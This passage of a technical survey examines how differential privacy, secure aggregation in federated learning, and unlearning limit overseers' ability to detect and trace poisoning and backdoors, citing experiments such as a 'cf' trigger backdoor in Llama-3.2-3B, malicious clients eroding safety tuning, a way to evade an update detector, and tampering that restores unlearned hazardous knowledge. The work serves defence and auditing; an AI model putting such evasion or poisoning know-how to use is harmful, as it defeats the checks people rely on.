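DP-SGD has a δ above zero, which weakens the limit further by adding δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the probability. If ε = 0.1 and δ is one in a million, this term is negligible for ten records but adds 21 percentage points for a hundred.

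The inequality also holds in the opposite direction, so removing the k records can divide a probability by at most e^(kε). This helps overseers because an attacker with few records cannot change the model much, but it also hampers them because an investigator cannot learn much from the model about whether it was trained on those records.

### A defence against poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting training data to change what a model learns, and a backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to show that private training resists such attacks. They describe the attacker's aim as a cost J, for example the model's average error on the labels the attacker wants it to give. With δ = 0 and a cost that is never negative,

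J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data)

To cut the cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records. A hundredfold cut requires changing at least 47 records at ε = 0.1, but may require changing only one at ε = 8.

Ma and colleagues also attacked simple private models, and the attacks grew stronger with more poisoned records and with larger ε. In data on 310 orthopaedic patients, they pushed a model with ε = 0.1 towards classifying a small cluster of abnormal spines as normal. At ε = 1, altering 100 of 1,598 wine records substantially raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. The attacks did less damage than the theoretical bound allows, either because the bound is loose for these models or because better attacks exist.

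*Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a modern language model with about three billion weights. They fine-tuned the model to classify 67,349 snippets of film reviews as positive or negative. In some snippets they inserted the meaningless word "cf" and assigned the label the attacker wanted. They then measured how often adding "cf" to new reviews produced that label.

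| Poisoned records | Attack success without privacy | With DP-SGD, ε = 1 | With DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

Private training almost eliminated the backdoor when 67 records were poisoned but had almost no effect when 3,367 were. Waheed and colleagues attribute this to how DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise. This suppresses a few outliers, but thousands of poisoned records push the model in the same direction, and limiting each record's influence does not stop their combined effect. Private training also reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews from about 96% to between 88% and 90% at ε = 1, and to about 94% at ε = 8. ONION, a defence that targets the trigger itself by deleting words a language model scores as out of place, kept the attack's success rate at around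 7% to 8% regardless of how many records were poisoned.

The formal guarantee does not explain the good result with 67 records, because even at ε = 1 the group privacy factor for that many records is e^67, which is too large to rule anything out. DP-SGD protected the model in practice against this attack, but an attacker who designs the poison with clipping and noise in mind might do better. Waheed and colleagues report conflicting results from earlier studies on simpler models. One found that private models could be more vulnerable than ordinary ones, and another attributed the benefit entirely to clipping, at values of ε too large for a meaningful guarantee.

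The gap between guarantee and practice is especially wide for large language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needed about 250 documents to poison models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, regardless of the size of the model or its training set. ε would have to be 0.004 to keep 250 records from raising the probability of an outcome from 1% to more than 2.7%. VaultGemma's ε of 2, which applies to each sequence of text, is 500 times larger.

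Many developers also apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, because the guarantee does not cover the pretraining data. Private fine-tuning also gives no guarantee against a backdoor that the model acquired earlier from poisoned data.

Newer work derives stronger guarantees from the same training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces the single pair of ε and δ with a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. A developer trains many models with DP-SGD, combines their outputs by vote, and uses the curve to calculate how many training records an attacker could add or remove without changing the result. The paper tested this on small image datasets and found that an earlier analysis had overstated the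 protection because it did not account for the greater effect of larger groups of records. The method lowers accuracy and adds computing time.

Such guarantees usually come from methods other than privacy. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes voting among models trained on different portions of the data as the most popular approach. If a developer splits the data into 100 parts and trains one model on each, ten poisoned records can affect at most ten votes, so the limit grows in proportion to the number of poisoned records instead of exponentially. Investigators can also examine or retrain the one model that saw a suspect record.

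For the values of ε common in practice, about 1 to 10, the standard differential privacy guarantee offers no meaningful protection against an attacker who controls dozens of training records. The experiments suggest that DP-SGD can still stop small attacks, but this side benefit of privacy is a poor substitute for checking the data.

### Tracing a fault to its data

An investigator who finds a fault in a model may ask whether the developer used certain records and whether those records caused the fault. Group privacy limits what can be learned from the model about their use. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, ten suspect records together are as hard to detect as a single record at ε = 1, so an investigator who starts from even odds can be right at most 73% of the time.

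Access helps less in establishing the cause. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the ideal test as retraining the model without a record and seeing how its behaviour changes. Because this usually takes too much computation, researchers estimate the change with influence functions, which calculate how giving one record slightly more weight would alter the model. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data can give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the task as predicting how the distribution of a model's outputs over many training runs depends on the data. Differential privacy directly limits how far one record can shift that distribution.

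At ε = 0.1, for example, a fault that appears in half of all training runs must still appear in at least 45% of runs when any one record is removed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would have to train the model about 1,700 times with the record and 1,700 times without it. Even the developer, who can read all the data, faces this difficulty.

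The same arithmetic can help the investigator. At ε = 0.1, raising a fault's probability from 1% to 50% takes at least 40 records, which rules out a single document as the cause. At ε = 8, one record could in theory cause that increase, so the guarantee no longer rules out a single document. Waheed and colleagues' results still suggest that a single document is an unlikely cause, since their backdoor was effective only when hundreds of records supported it.

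It is not known how much accuracy tracing loses in practice when models are trained with differential privacy. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) tested models trained without it. When those models reproduced personal details from their training data, its method correctly identified the source record in up to 94% of cases for the largest version of GPT-2, and in 70% and 79% for two Qwen models. No comparable measurement appears to exist for privately trained models. A fair test would need faults that survive private training, because a model that no longer reproduces personal details has no such leaks to trace.

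### Noise in the audit's own results

Differential privacy can also affect an audit when the developer has not used it in training. A hospital might let an outside auditor ask how often a diagnostic model errs for each patient group, but add noise to the answers to protect the patients in the test data. The Laplace mechanism, a standard way to do this, scales the noise to the largest effect one person can have on the answer, as Ferry and colleagues explain. One patient can change a count of errors by at most 1, so the noise in the count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, whatever the size of the group.

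Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of patients in a large group and 10% in a group of 50. The smaller group then has five errors. At ε = 0.1, the noise in that count has a standard deviation of about 14. Divided by 50 patients, that is 28 percentage points, far more than the real difference of 5. Even if the auditor knew the large group's rate exactly, there would be a 39% chance that the model would appear more accurate for the smaller group. At ε = 1, that chance falls to 4%.

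As a group gets larger, the noise that differential privacy adds to its error rate shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error, which comes from testing only some patients. The noise is inversely proportional to the size of the group, and the sampling error to the square root of that size. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points for a group with a true error rate of 10%.

| Patients in the group | Sampling error | Privacy noise, ε = 1 | Privacy noise, ε = 0.1 |
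|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

At ε = 1, privacy noise is smaller than sampling error in every row, so an auditor who cannot detect a difference mostly needs more patients. At ε = 0.1, privacy noise is the larger source of error until the group reaches about 2,200 patients. An auditor can still detect a very large difference in a small group. The 20-point drop in accuracy that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found for the digit 8 would usually be visible with 50 test cases at ε = 1, but not at ε = 0.1.

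Auditors also ask more than one question. If an auditor has a total budget of ε = 1 and wants ten measures for the same patients, such as missed diagnoses and false alarms for several versions of the model, an even split leaves ε = 0.1 for each. Dividing patients by age, sex and ethnicity at once does not use more budget, because each patient falls into only one combination, but it makes the groups smaller. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's age classifier had 72 such combinations.

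An auditor can reduce the effect of the noise by choosing a few important comparisons in advance and asking for extra test cases from small groups. The hospital can safely publish how much noise it adds, so the auditor can calculate a margin of error and avoid mistaking an inconclusive result for evidence of equal treatment. If the groups are too small for this to work, the auditor needs either the exact counts, under a duty of confidentiality, or a separate test set from people who have agreed to its use.

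## Federated training when the server cannot inspect contributions

In federated learning, the participants, or clients, keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two common settings. In one, the clients are phones or other devices, and each is likely to take part only once. In the other, 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together over many rounds.

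A round has four steps:

1. The server selects some clients and sends them the current model. A phone system typically selects 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of a million or more.
2. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference is its update.
3. The clients send their updates to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the model.

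A phone system typically repeats this 500 to 10,000 times over one to ten days.

An update contains less information than the data used to compute it, but it can still reveal that data. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes how a server that sees one client's update can closely approximate the client's training examples by searching for examples that would produce the same update. Secure aggregation blocks this search by showing the server only the sum of the updates, which also prevents the server from checking any single update for sabotage.

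### How secure aggregation hides an outlier

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 3 and 10. Each pair agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B share the mask 5, A and C share −4, and B and C share 7.

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +5 − 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | −5 + 7 | 5 |
| C | 10 | +4 − 7 | 7 |
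| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum of 15 and average of 5. But it cannot detect that C's update was much larger than the others, because three updates of 5 with different masks would have produced the same messages. A real update contains thousands or millions of numbers, each with its own masks, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so every masked value looks random.

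If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server computes 3 + 5 = 8, but the true sum of A's and B's updates is 5. The extra 3 comes from the masks that A and B each shared with C. Practical protocols therefore have clients give one another pieces of the secrets used to generate their masks, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks.

Many defences against poisoning depend on comparing updates. The median of 2, 3 and 10 is 3. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, which also gives 3. Krum selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, here 2 or 3. Any of these would stop C's 10 from pulling the result up to 5. None of them works on the masked values, because their order and the distances between them depend on the random masks.

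Avent and colleagues wrote in 2019 that secure aggregation "generally makes defenses against adversarial attacks more difficult to implement". Secure aggregation is efficient because it only adds updates, whereas finding a median requires comparing and sorting them. Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* that robust aggregation methods, which limit the effect of bad updates, still typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates.

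Secure aggregation also makes it harder to trace a model's strengths or faults to individual participants. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a project in which pharmaceutical companies trained a shared model, and notes that secure aggregation made it harder to measure how useful each company's contribution was. An overseer would have the same difficulty identifying which company's data introduced a fault.

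### What one malicious client can do

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter et al., 2021) measured the damage that one malicious client could do in simulations with two small image classifiers. Each round involved 30 or 40 clients, including the malicious one, which tried to plant a backdoor that would, for example, make the model label green cars as birds. With no limit on the size of updates, the malicious client succeeded in a single round by sending an outsized update. When it took part in every round, the model gave the attacker's answer on more than 95% of the targeted handwritten digits and more than 80% of the targeted photographs. Attackers try to keep the model accurate on everything else, so an overseer who checks only overall accuracy may miss the backdoor.

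Limiting the size of each update prevented these attacks, with hardly any loss of accuracy on the main task. The limit was much less effective when the attacker chose rare targets, such as sevens written in the European style or aircraft in one airline's colours. Few honest clients have such images, so their updates do little to counteract the backdoor. Lycklama and colleagues connect this to Feldman's theory that a model must memorise rare examples to do well. A model that can learn rare cases from only a few clients can also learn false ones if those clients are malicious.

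Avent and colleagues report that backdoors aimed at rare inputs can also get past clipping and noise, which is consistent with differential privacy being a limited defence against poisoning.

### Checking updates without reading them

Lycklama and colleagues designed RoFL to enforce a size limit under secure aggregation. Each client sends a commitment, which hides its update and prevents the client from changing it later, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the update is no larger than the limit. If the limit were 4, client C could contribute at most 4 instead of 10, which would lower the average from 5 to 3. The server learns nothing about individual updates except whether each one passed the check.

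The overhead grows with the size of the model, because the proof has to cover every number in the update. RoFL keeps the proofs short, verifies them in batches and reduces the number of checks. Its developers report that it can handle models of the size used in real federated systems, though in 2021 those models were far smaller than current language models.

A size limit also applies to each update separately. *PriRoAgg* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a malicious client can stay under the limit and still plant a backdoor, because the server never compares its update with the others.

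#### Robust averages built from sums

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, found a way to compare updates using only secure sums. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point z that minimises

Σ αₖ · ‖z − wₖ‖

where wₖ is client k's version of the model and αₖ is its weight. Because the formula uses distances rather than squared distances, a far-off value pulls on the result less than it would pull on an average.

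The server approaches this point through repeated guesses. It sends each guess to the clients, which calculate their own distances from it. A secure weighted average, giving less weight to clients that are further away, then becomes the next guess. For the updates 2, 3 and 10, a first guess of 5 leads to about 4.0, then 3.4, then 3.1, approaching the median of 3. The server receives only the averages. According to Pillutla and colleagues, the method requires three times as much communication as ordinary averaging. It tolerates corruption in up to half the clients by weight.

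However, it relies on clients to report their distances honestly. Pillutla and colleagues allow for clients that submit any model they like, but not for clients that also cheat during aggregation, and they state that no method built only from secure averages can withstand such cheating. Large models are also a difficulty, because the possible error of the geometric median, the ordinary median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of weights, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*.

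Any method that gives less weight to unusual updates can also harm honest clients with unusual data. Avent and colleagues warn that a server may mistake such users for noise, and these may be the same small groups for which an auditor wants to check the model's accuracy.

#### Secure sums within small groups

Zhu and colleagues divide the clients into random groups, average the updates within each group and apply a robust method to the group averages. If secure aggregation runs separately in each group, the server can discard a suspicious group without seeing any individual update.

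The size of the groups determines how much privacy the clients give up. For a round of 40 clients, four of them malicious, the table shows the average number of groups that would contain at least one malicious client.

| Clients per group | Number of groups | Groups with a malicious client | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 3.8 | 19% |
| 4 | 10 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 10 | 4 | 2.8 | 70% |
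| 40 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |

With groups of four, most of the group averages are still clean and their median is a reasonable guide, but with groups of ten, most are contaminated and the median no longer helps. Each honest client's update is therefore combined with only three others instead of 39. Zhu and colleagues assume that the server does not control any clients. If the server controlled three members of a group of four, it could subtract their updates from the group's sum to recover the fourth member's update.

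#### Revealing chosen statistics

Some protocols give the server just enough information to compare updates. Hou and colleagues point out that BREA and ByzSecAgg, two protocols that use a version of Krum, reveal the distance between every pair of updates. In the example with updates of 2, 3 and 10, the distances are 1, 7 and 8, which exposes C as the outlier. But since the server also knows that the sum is 15, only two sets of updates are possible: 2, 3 and 10, or 8, 7 and 0. When updates have many dimensions, more sets are possible, but the distances can still help a server reconstruct individual updates.

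PriRoAgg is stricter and lets the server learn only Σ φ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is client i's update, φ is a chosen statistic, and the sum is over all clients. If φ(x) = x, this is ordinary secure aggregation. In one version, φ also includes the sign of each number in the update, so the server learns how many clients would raise each weight and how many would lower it. If too few clients agree on the direction, the server reverses the combined change to that weight. This defends against backdoors, but it would miss the outlier in the example because all three updates are positive. A second version uses the geometric median.

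PriRoAgg requires clients to prove that they calculated their statistics correctly, which Pillutla and colleagues' method does not. But every client must send encrypted pieces of its update and proof to every other client through the server. With 1,000 clients, this takes about a million messages in the first step of each round. The protocol also assumes that the server follows the rules, even if it tries to learn what it can from the messages.

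Homomorphic encryption could in principle hide the individual updates during a more complicated comparison. Hou and colleagues estimate that it requires 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as unencrypted federated learning. The systems they cite that used it for robust aggregation handled only simple logistic regression models.

#### Aggregation inside attested hardware

An enclave avoids most of this overhead. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can read them. Software inside the enclave can then calculate a median, run Krum or apply any other test to the individual updates, and release only the result. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system in which a device checks that the enclave is running the published code before sending it any data. Outsiders can therefore read the code to find out which checks the server applies.

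*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) lists less work for clients as one advantage of this approach over cryptographic protocols in which the parties compute jointly. The federated system for agriculture in *Private Computation Space* (2026) uses enclaves to avoid the computation those protocols require. Enclaves can add little overhead. Birgersson, Artho and Balliu (2024), in *Sharing without Showing*, measured an average overhead of 1.6 times for sums, histograms and similar calculations in an Intel SGX enclave, but did not test federated learning.

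Enclaves give overseers the most freedom of these options, because software inside them can examine every update and developers can change the test when a new attack appears. But clients have to trust the hardware's manufacturer as well as the cryptography, and someone has to confirm that the published code doesn't leak the updates.

### Malicious clients and language models

Companies can also use federated learning for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some clients train on harmful answers. They tuned Llama 2, an open model with seven billion weights, over 100 rounds. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server selected three clients for each round.

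The table shows what percentage of the model's responses to harmful requests an automated judge rated safe. The honest clients used real conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients used either the existing BeaverTails dataset or examples generated by another model.

| Honest data | Malicious data | No attack | Attack | Best of six defences | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
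| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.2% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 84.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.2% | 11.4% | 16.7% | 83.1% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.3% | 12.3% | 14.0% | 82.1% |
| WildChat | Generated | 43.3% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 72.5% |

The six defences, which included the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, barely helped even though they had full access to the individual updates. Ye and colleagues explain that an honest client trains the model to answer ordinary questions directly and in detail, while a malicious client trains it to answer harmful ones in the same way, so their updates look alike. In one test, Krum rejected two honest clients. The attack also hardly affected the model's usefulness, so ordinary quality checks would have missed it. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, the model's helpfulness score was 4.19 without the attack and 4.14 with it.

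The repair in the last column works under secure aggregation because it requires no access to individual updates. After the final round, the server trains the combined model a little further on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers written by another language model. The repaired models were safer than models that had never been attacked, presumably because the honest clients' data contained few examples of refusing harmful requests. Results with 50 and 100 clients were similar. When the model under repair wrote its own examples, the gain was smaller, with 58% to 73% of responses rated safe.

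This is the strongest evidence that an overseer can sometimes manage without seeing the updates, but it covers only one kind of damage. The judge assessed responses to openly harmful requests, so the results do not establish whether the repair would remove a backdoor activated only by a secret trigger. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a different attack, in which malicious clients make the shared model refuse to discuss a chosen topic. An evaluation that counts refusals as safe would not detect this attack.

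Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, obtained better results by inspecting each update with a detector trained for the purpose. In their tests, each client trained a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA adapter, instead of the whole model. Before federated training began, they collected adapter updates from honest and malicious training and fitted a simple formula to tell them apart:

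s = σ(a·x + c)

Here x is the change in part of the adapter, a and c are values learned from the labelled examples, and the function σ turns the result into a probability that the client is malicious. The server gives less weight to clients with high scores.

In a test on Llama 3.1, 30% of clients were malicious and used BeaverTails, while the honest clients used LMSYS-Chat. With plain averaging, 14.8% of the model's responses were safe. The best of seven existing defences raised this to 20.6%, and the best version of the detector raised it to 77.1%, about the same as with no attack. When the honest clients used WildChat instead, all seven existing defences did slightly worse than plain averaging on this measure, while the best version of the detector again restored the original level of safety.

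Ye and colleagues saw no clear clusters when they compared updates with one another, but Tao and colleagues' detector could separate sabotaged updates from honest ones because it had been trained on labelled examples. Individual updates therefore contain evidence of sabotage, which secure aggregation hides. The published detector has to read each client's update, but it could run inside an enclave. Because its formula is simple, a client might also be able to prove its score without revealing the update, as clients in RoFL do for update size.

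The detector may also miss attacks unlike those it was trained on. The version with the best result on LMSYS-Chat examines a second adapter that each client trains only for inspection. A client that controls its own software could presumably evade detection by training that adapter on harmless data. Another version averages a client's scores over several rounds, which suits a group of hospitals better than a phone system in which each device takes part once.

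### Finding faults in data that nobody can inspect

Most faults in training data are accidents, and a developer would normally find them by looking at examples. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, list six tasks that usually require this:

- checking that the data look as expected
- examining the model's mistakes
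- finding words or categories the model does not know
- investigating poor accuracy for particular groups
- labelling examples by hand
- finding kinds of cases that are missing from the training data

In federated learning the developer can do none of these directly, even without secure aggregation.

Augenstein and colleagues proposed using federated learning and differential privacy to train a second model that generates artificial examples resembling the hidden data. They tested this on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. They introduced a fault that joined the first two words of 10% of sentences, so the software treated "i have" as a single unknown word. A developer would see a rise in unknown words without knowing the cause. The researchers trained a generator only on the unknown words. Its most likely outputs were programming terms such as "regex" and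 "xcode" when there was no fault, but included "i have", "i am" and "you can" when there was, which made the problem obvious. The privacy guarantee was ε = 9.22 for all of a user's data together.

In a second test, they imagined a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques, with a fault that swaps black and white on half of users' phones. They trained one image generator on data from users whose app worked well and another on data from users whose app worked badly. The second generator produced characters with inverted colours, which were crude but clear enough to identify the fault.

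The privacy result for this second test is an extrapolation. The simulation had only 3,400 users and an ε of about ten million, which gives no protection. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that a real system with two million users, and 1,000 in each round, could add enough noise to lower ε to between 1.48 and 2.38 without making the images worse.

Both faults affected a large share of the data. The researchers acknowledge that faults in a small amount of data need further work, and that repeated attempts to tune a generator use up privacy budget. A generator trained with differential privacy is least likely to reproduce data that only a few clients have, so it is a poor tool for finding a few poisoned contributions.

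Developers may also be unable to see whose data are missing. Avent and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. If phones train only while charging, the time of day affects whether day-shift or night-shift workers take part. If the server keeps only the fastest responses, owners of newer phones have more influence. An overseer can look for these effects by having clients test the finished model on their own data and report accuracy by group.

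### How much privacy secure aggregation adds

The protection that secure aggregation gives clients depends on how the server behaves, which makes the loss of oversight harder to accept. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports a test of an attack that uses a client's update to guess which images were in that client's training data. When the attack labelled an image as part of the data, it was right up to 70% of the time without secure aggregation and about 50% of the time with it, which is no better than chance. This is expected, because a masked update looks like random numbers. The result shows that the masks hide individual updates, but it does not show that the server can safely see their sum.

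*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) states that secure aggregation hides the messages but does not by itself limit what the published result reveals about a donor. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that reveal information about individual clients from the sums alone, by combining many rounds.

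Pasquini and colleagues go further and argue that current systems offer a "false sense of security". A dishonest server can send one client the real model and send the others a version altered so that their updates are zero. The sum is then the first client's update, however many clients take part. If the server did this to A and B in the earlier example, the sum would be 10, the value C had tried to hide. The attack works even if the aggregation protocol is perfect, because the server controls what the clients put into it. Clients could prevent this version of the attack by confirming that they had all received the same model.

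Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, adds that a dishonest server could invent fake clients to surround a real one. He proposes that each client instead add noise to its own update, in proportion to the number of clients. Averaging the updates partly cancels the independent noise, dividing its standard deviation by the square root of the number of clients. If 10,000 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1. With three clients it would be 5.8, more than the average of 5 in the example. The method therefore suits training across many phones much better than training across a few organisations. Gilbert tested it against known attacks that reconstruct data, which is weaker evidence than a formal limit on what any attacker could learn.

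If clients added noise locally instead of using secure aggregation, the server would again receive a separate update from each client. It could then reject outsized updates without cryptographic proofs and trace them to their source. But noise strong enough to protect honest clients would also conceal subtler sabotage. Hou and colleagues warn that many robust methods may be unable to distinguish a malicious update from an honest one with noise added.

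## Unlearning and what tests can show afterwards

Differential privacy and federated training limit what a model learns about a person. Developers apply unlearning after training, often for legal reasons. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) cite laws in the European Union, California and Canada that let people ask organisations to erase their data. Developers also use unlearning to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, or to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful.

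Developers often use the same algorithms to erase a person's data and to remove a capability, but these are different tasks, and results about one may not hold for the other. Personal facts are largely separate from one another. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, point out that nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another's, whereas knowledge of cyberattacks overlaps with ordinary knowledge of computer security. Erasing personal data is meant to remove the deleted records' influence on the model, while removing a capability is meant to leave the model unable to help with a dangerous task, whichever records it learned from and even if someone tries hard to restore the ability.

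### Exact unlearning by retraining

Because training involves chance, Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning by comparing two distributions of models. One contains the models a developer could get by training on a dataset that includes Anna's medical file and then unlearning the file. The other contains the models the developer could get by training without the file from the start. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical. Differential privacy does not meet this standard, because it still allows each record to have a small influence on the model.

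The simplest exact method is to delete the file and retrain from scratch, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. SISA, a scheme from Bourtoule and colleagues, reduces that computation. Suppose a hospital splits 100,000 records into 20 shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each. It adds each shard's records to training in 50 slices of 100, and saves a copy of the model's weights, known as a checkpoint, before adding each slice. The 20 models answer questions by majority vote.

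If Anna's file is in slice 31 of shard 7, the hospital deletes the file, reloads the checkpoint saved just before slice 31, and retrains from there without it. The other 19 models were never trained on her file, so they stay as they are.

The saving shrinks as requests accumulate, because they affect more shards. The table gives the results Bourtoule and colleagues report for 20 shards and 50 slices. The third column is calculated assuming the requests arrive together and are spread randomly across shards.

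| Task | Deletion requests | Shards affected, on average | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| House numbers | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The loss on photographs is large because each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data. Starting from a model already trained on other images cut the loss to about 2 points, but the sharding does not cover the data used to train that starting model. Sharding would cause the same problem for a language model that needs nearly all of its data to perform well, which is why most work on language models uses approximate methods.

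### Approximate unlearning and suppression

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights, usually through a short period of further training. Many methods adjust the weights to increase

(1/|F|) Σ ℓ(z) + λ · (1/|R|) Σ r(z)

F is the set of examples to forget, and ℓ is the model's error on each of them. R is a sample of the data to keep, and r is higher when the model behaves as it did before on that sample. λ sets the balance between forgetting F and preserving behaviour on R. Other methods disrupt the activations that the unwanted material produces, or train the model to reply that it does not know.

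None of this requires the information to leave the weights. A model may stop giving Anna's postcode because training has made that answer very unlikely, even though the weights still encode it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this behavioural suppression and distinguishes it from true forgetting, in which the model behaves like one that never had the data. It classes most gradient-based methods as suppression. Evaluators who only ask the model questions and read its answers can mistake suppression for forgetting.

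Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B to memorise the personal details of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods. With one method, DeepSeek-7B gave nonsensical answers to questions about the deleted postcodes and scored 100% for forgetting. But the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcode information from the probabilities that the model assigned to possible letters and digits. Another method, which teaches the model to decline such questions, scored 82% for forgetting years of birth, but the score fell to 3% when the researchers considered only possible years.

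They also trained a model without the deleted records and applied the same recovery method. The method did no better than chance on this model, so the recovered details must have come from the unlearned models' weights. But the postcode test covered only five people, and the models had memorised the details exactly through recent fine-tuning. Facts that appeared only once in pretraining data may be harder to recover.

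### Brief retraining, new questions and compression

The most direct comparison between tests of outputs and tests that alter the model is in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the weights or activations. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 25%.

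| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

An auditor who could only prompt the models would have concluded that most of these methods worked. Tampering brought seven of the eight models back to at least 57%, and 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the unlearning. TAR resisted tampering best, but it left the model barely fluent, with a conversation score of 0.12, down from 0.78 for the original.

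The fine-tuning attacks that targeted the removed knowledge used biology papers, so some of the gain could be new learning rather than recovery. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for testing models that handle both images and text, controls for this by giving the same brief retraining to a reference model that was never trained on the deleted data. It counts only the unlearned model's extra gain as recovery.

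Tampering tests are also useful when outsiders will never get the weights. Che and colleagues found that the success of fine-tuning attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks and usually exceeded it. An overseer can therefore use brief fine-tuning to estimate how much an undiscovered prompt might extract, but this requires permission to change the model.

A model trained to refuse a question can sometimes still reveal the answer when asked in a different way. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse 159 geography questions, such as what a country's capital is. The models refused all of them. But when asked whether particular cities were the right answer, they identified the correct city 90.8% of the time when it was among the candidates, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

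This shows that the models still held many of the facts, but not that an attacker would have gained much. A weaker model had supplied the candidate answers, and across all 159 questions its most common suggestion was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the defended models' choice.

Proud and Fram also tried to remove the ability to write Perl programs. In all five runs, editing a single layer of the network reduced this ability while keeping damage to other skills within their limits. Each edited model regained at least half of the lost performance after training on eight examples.

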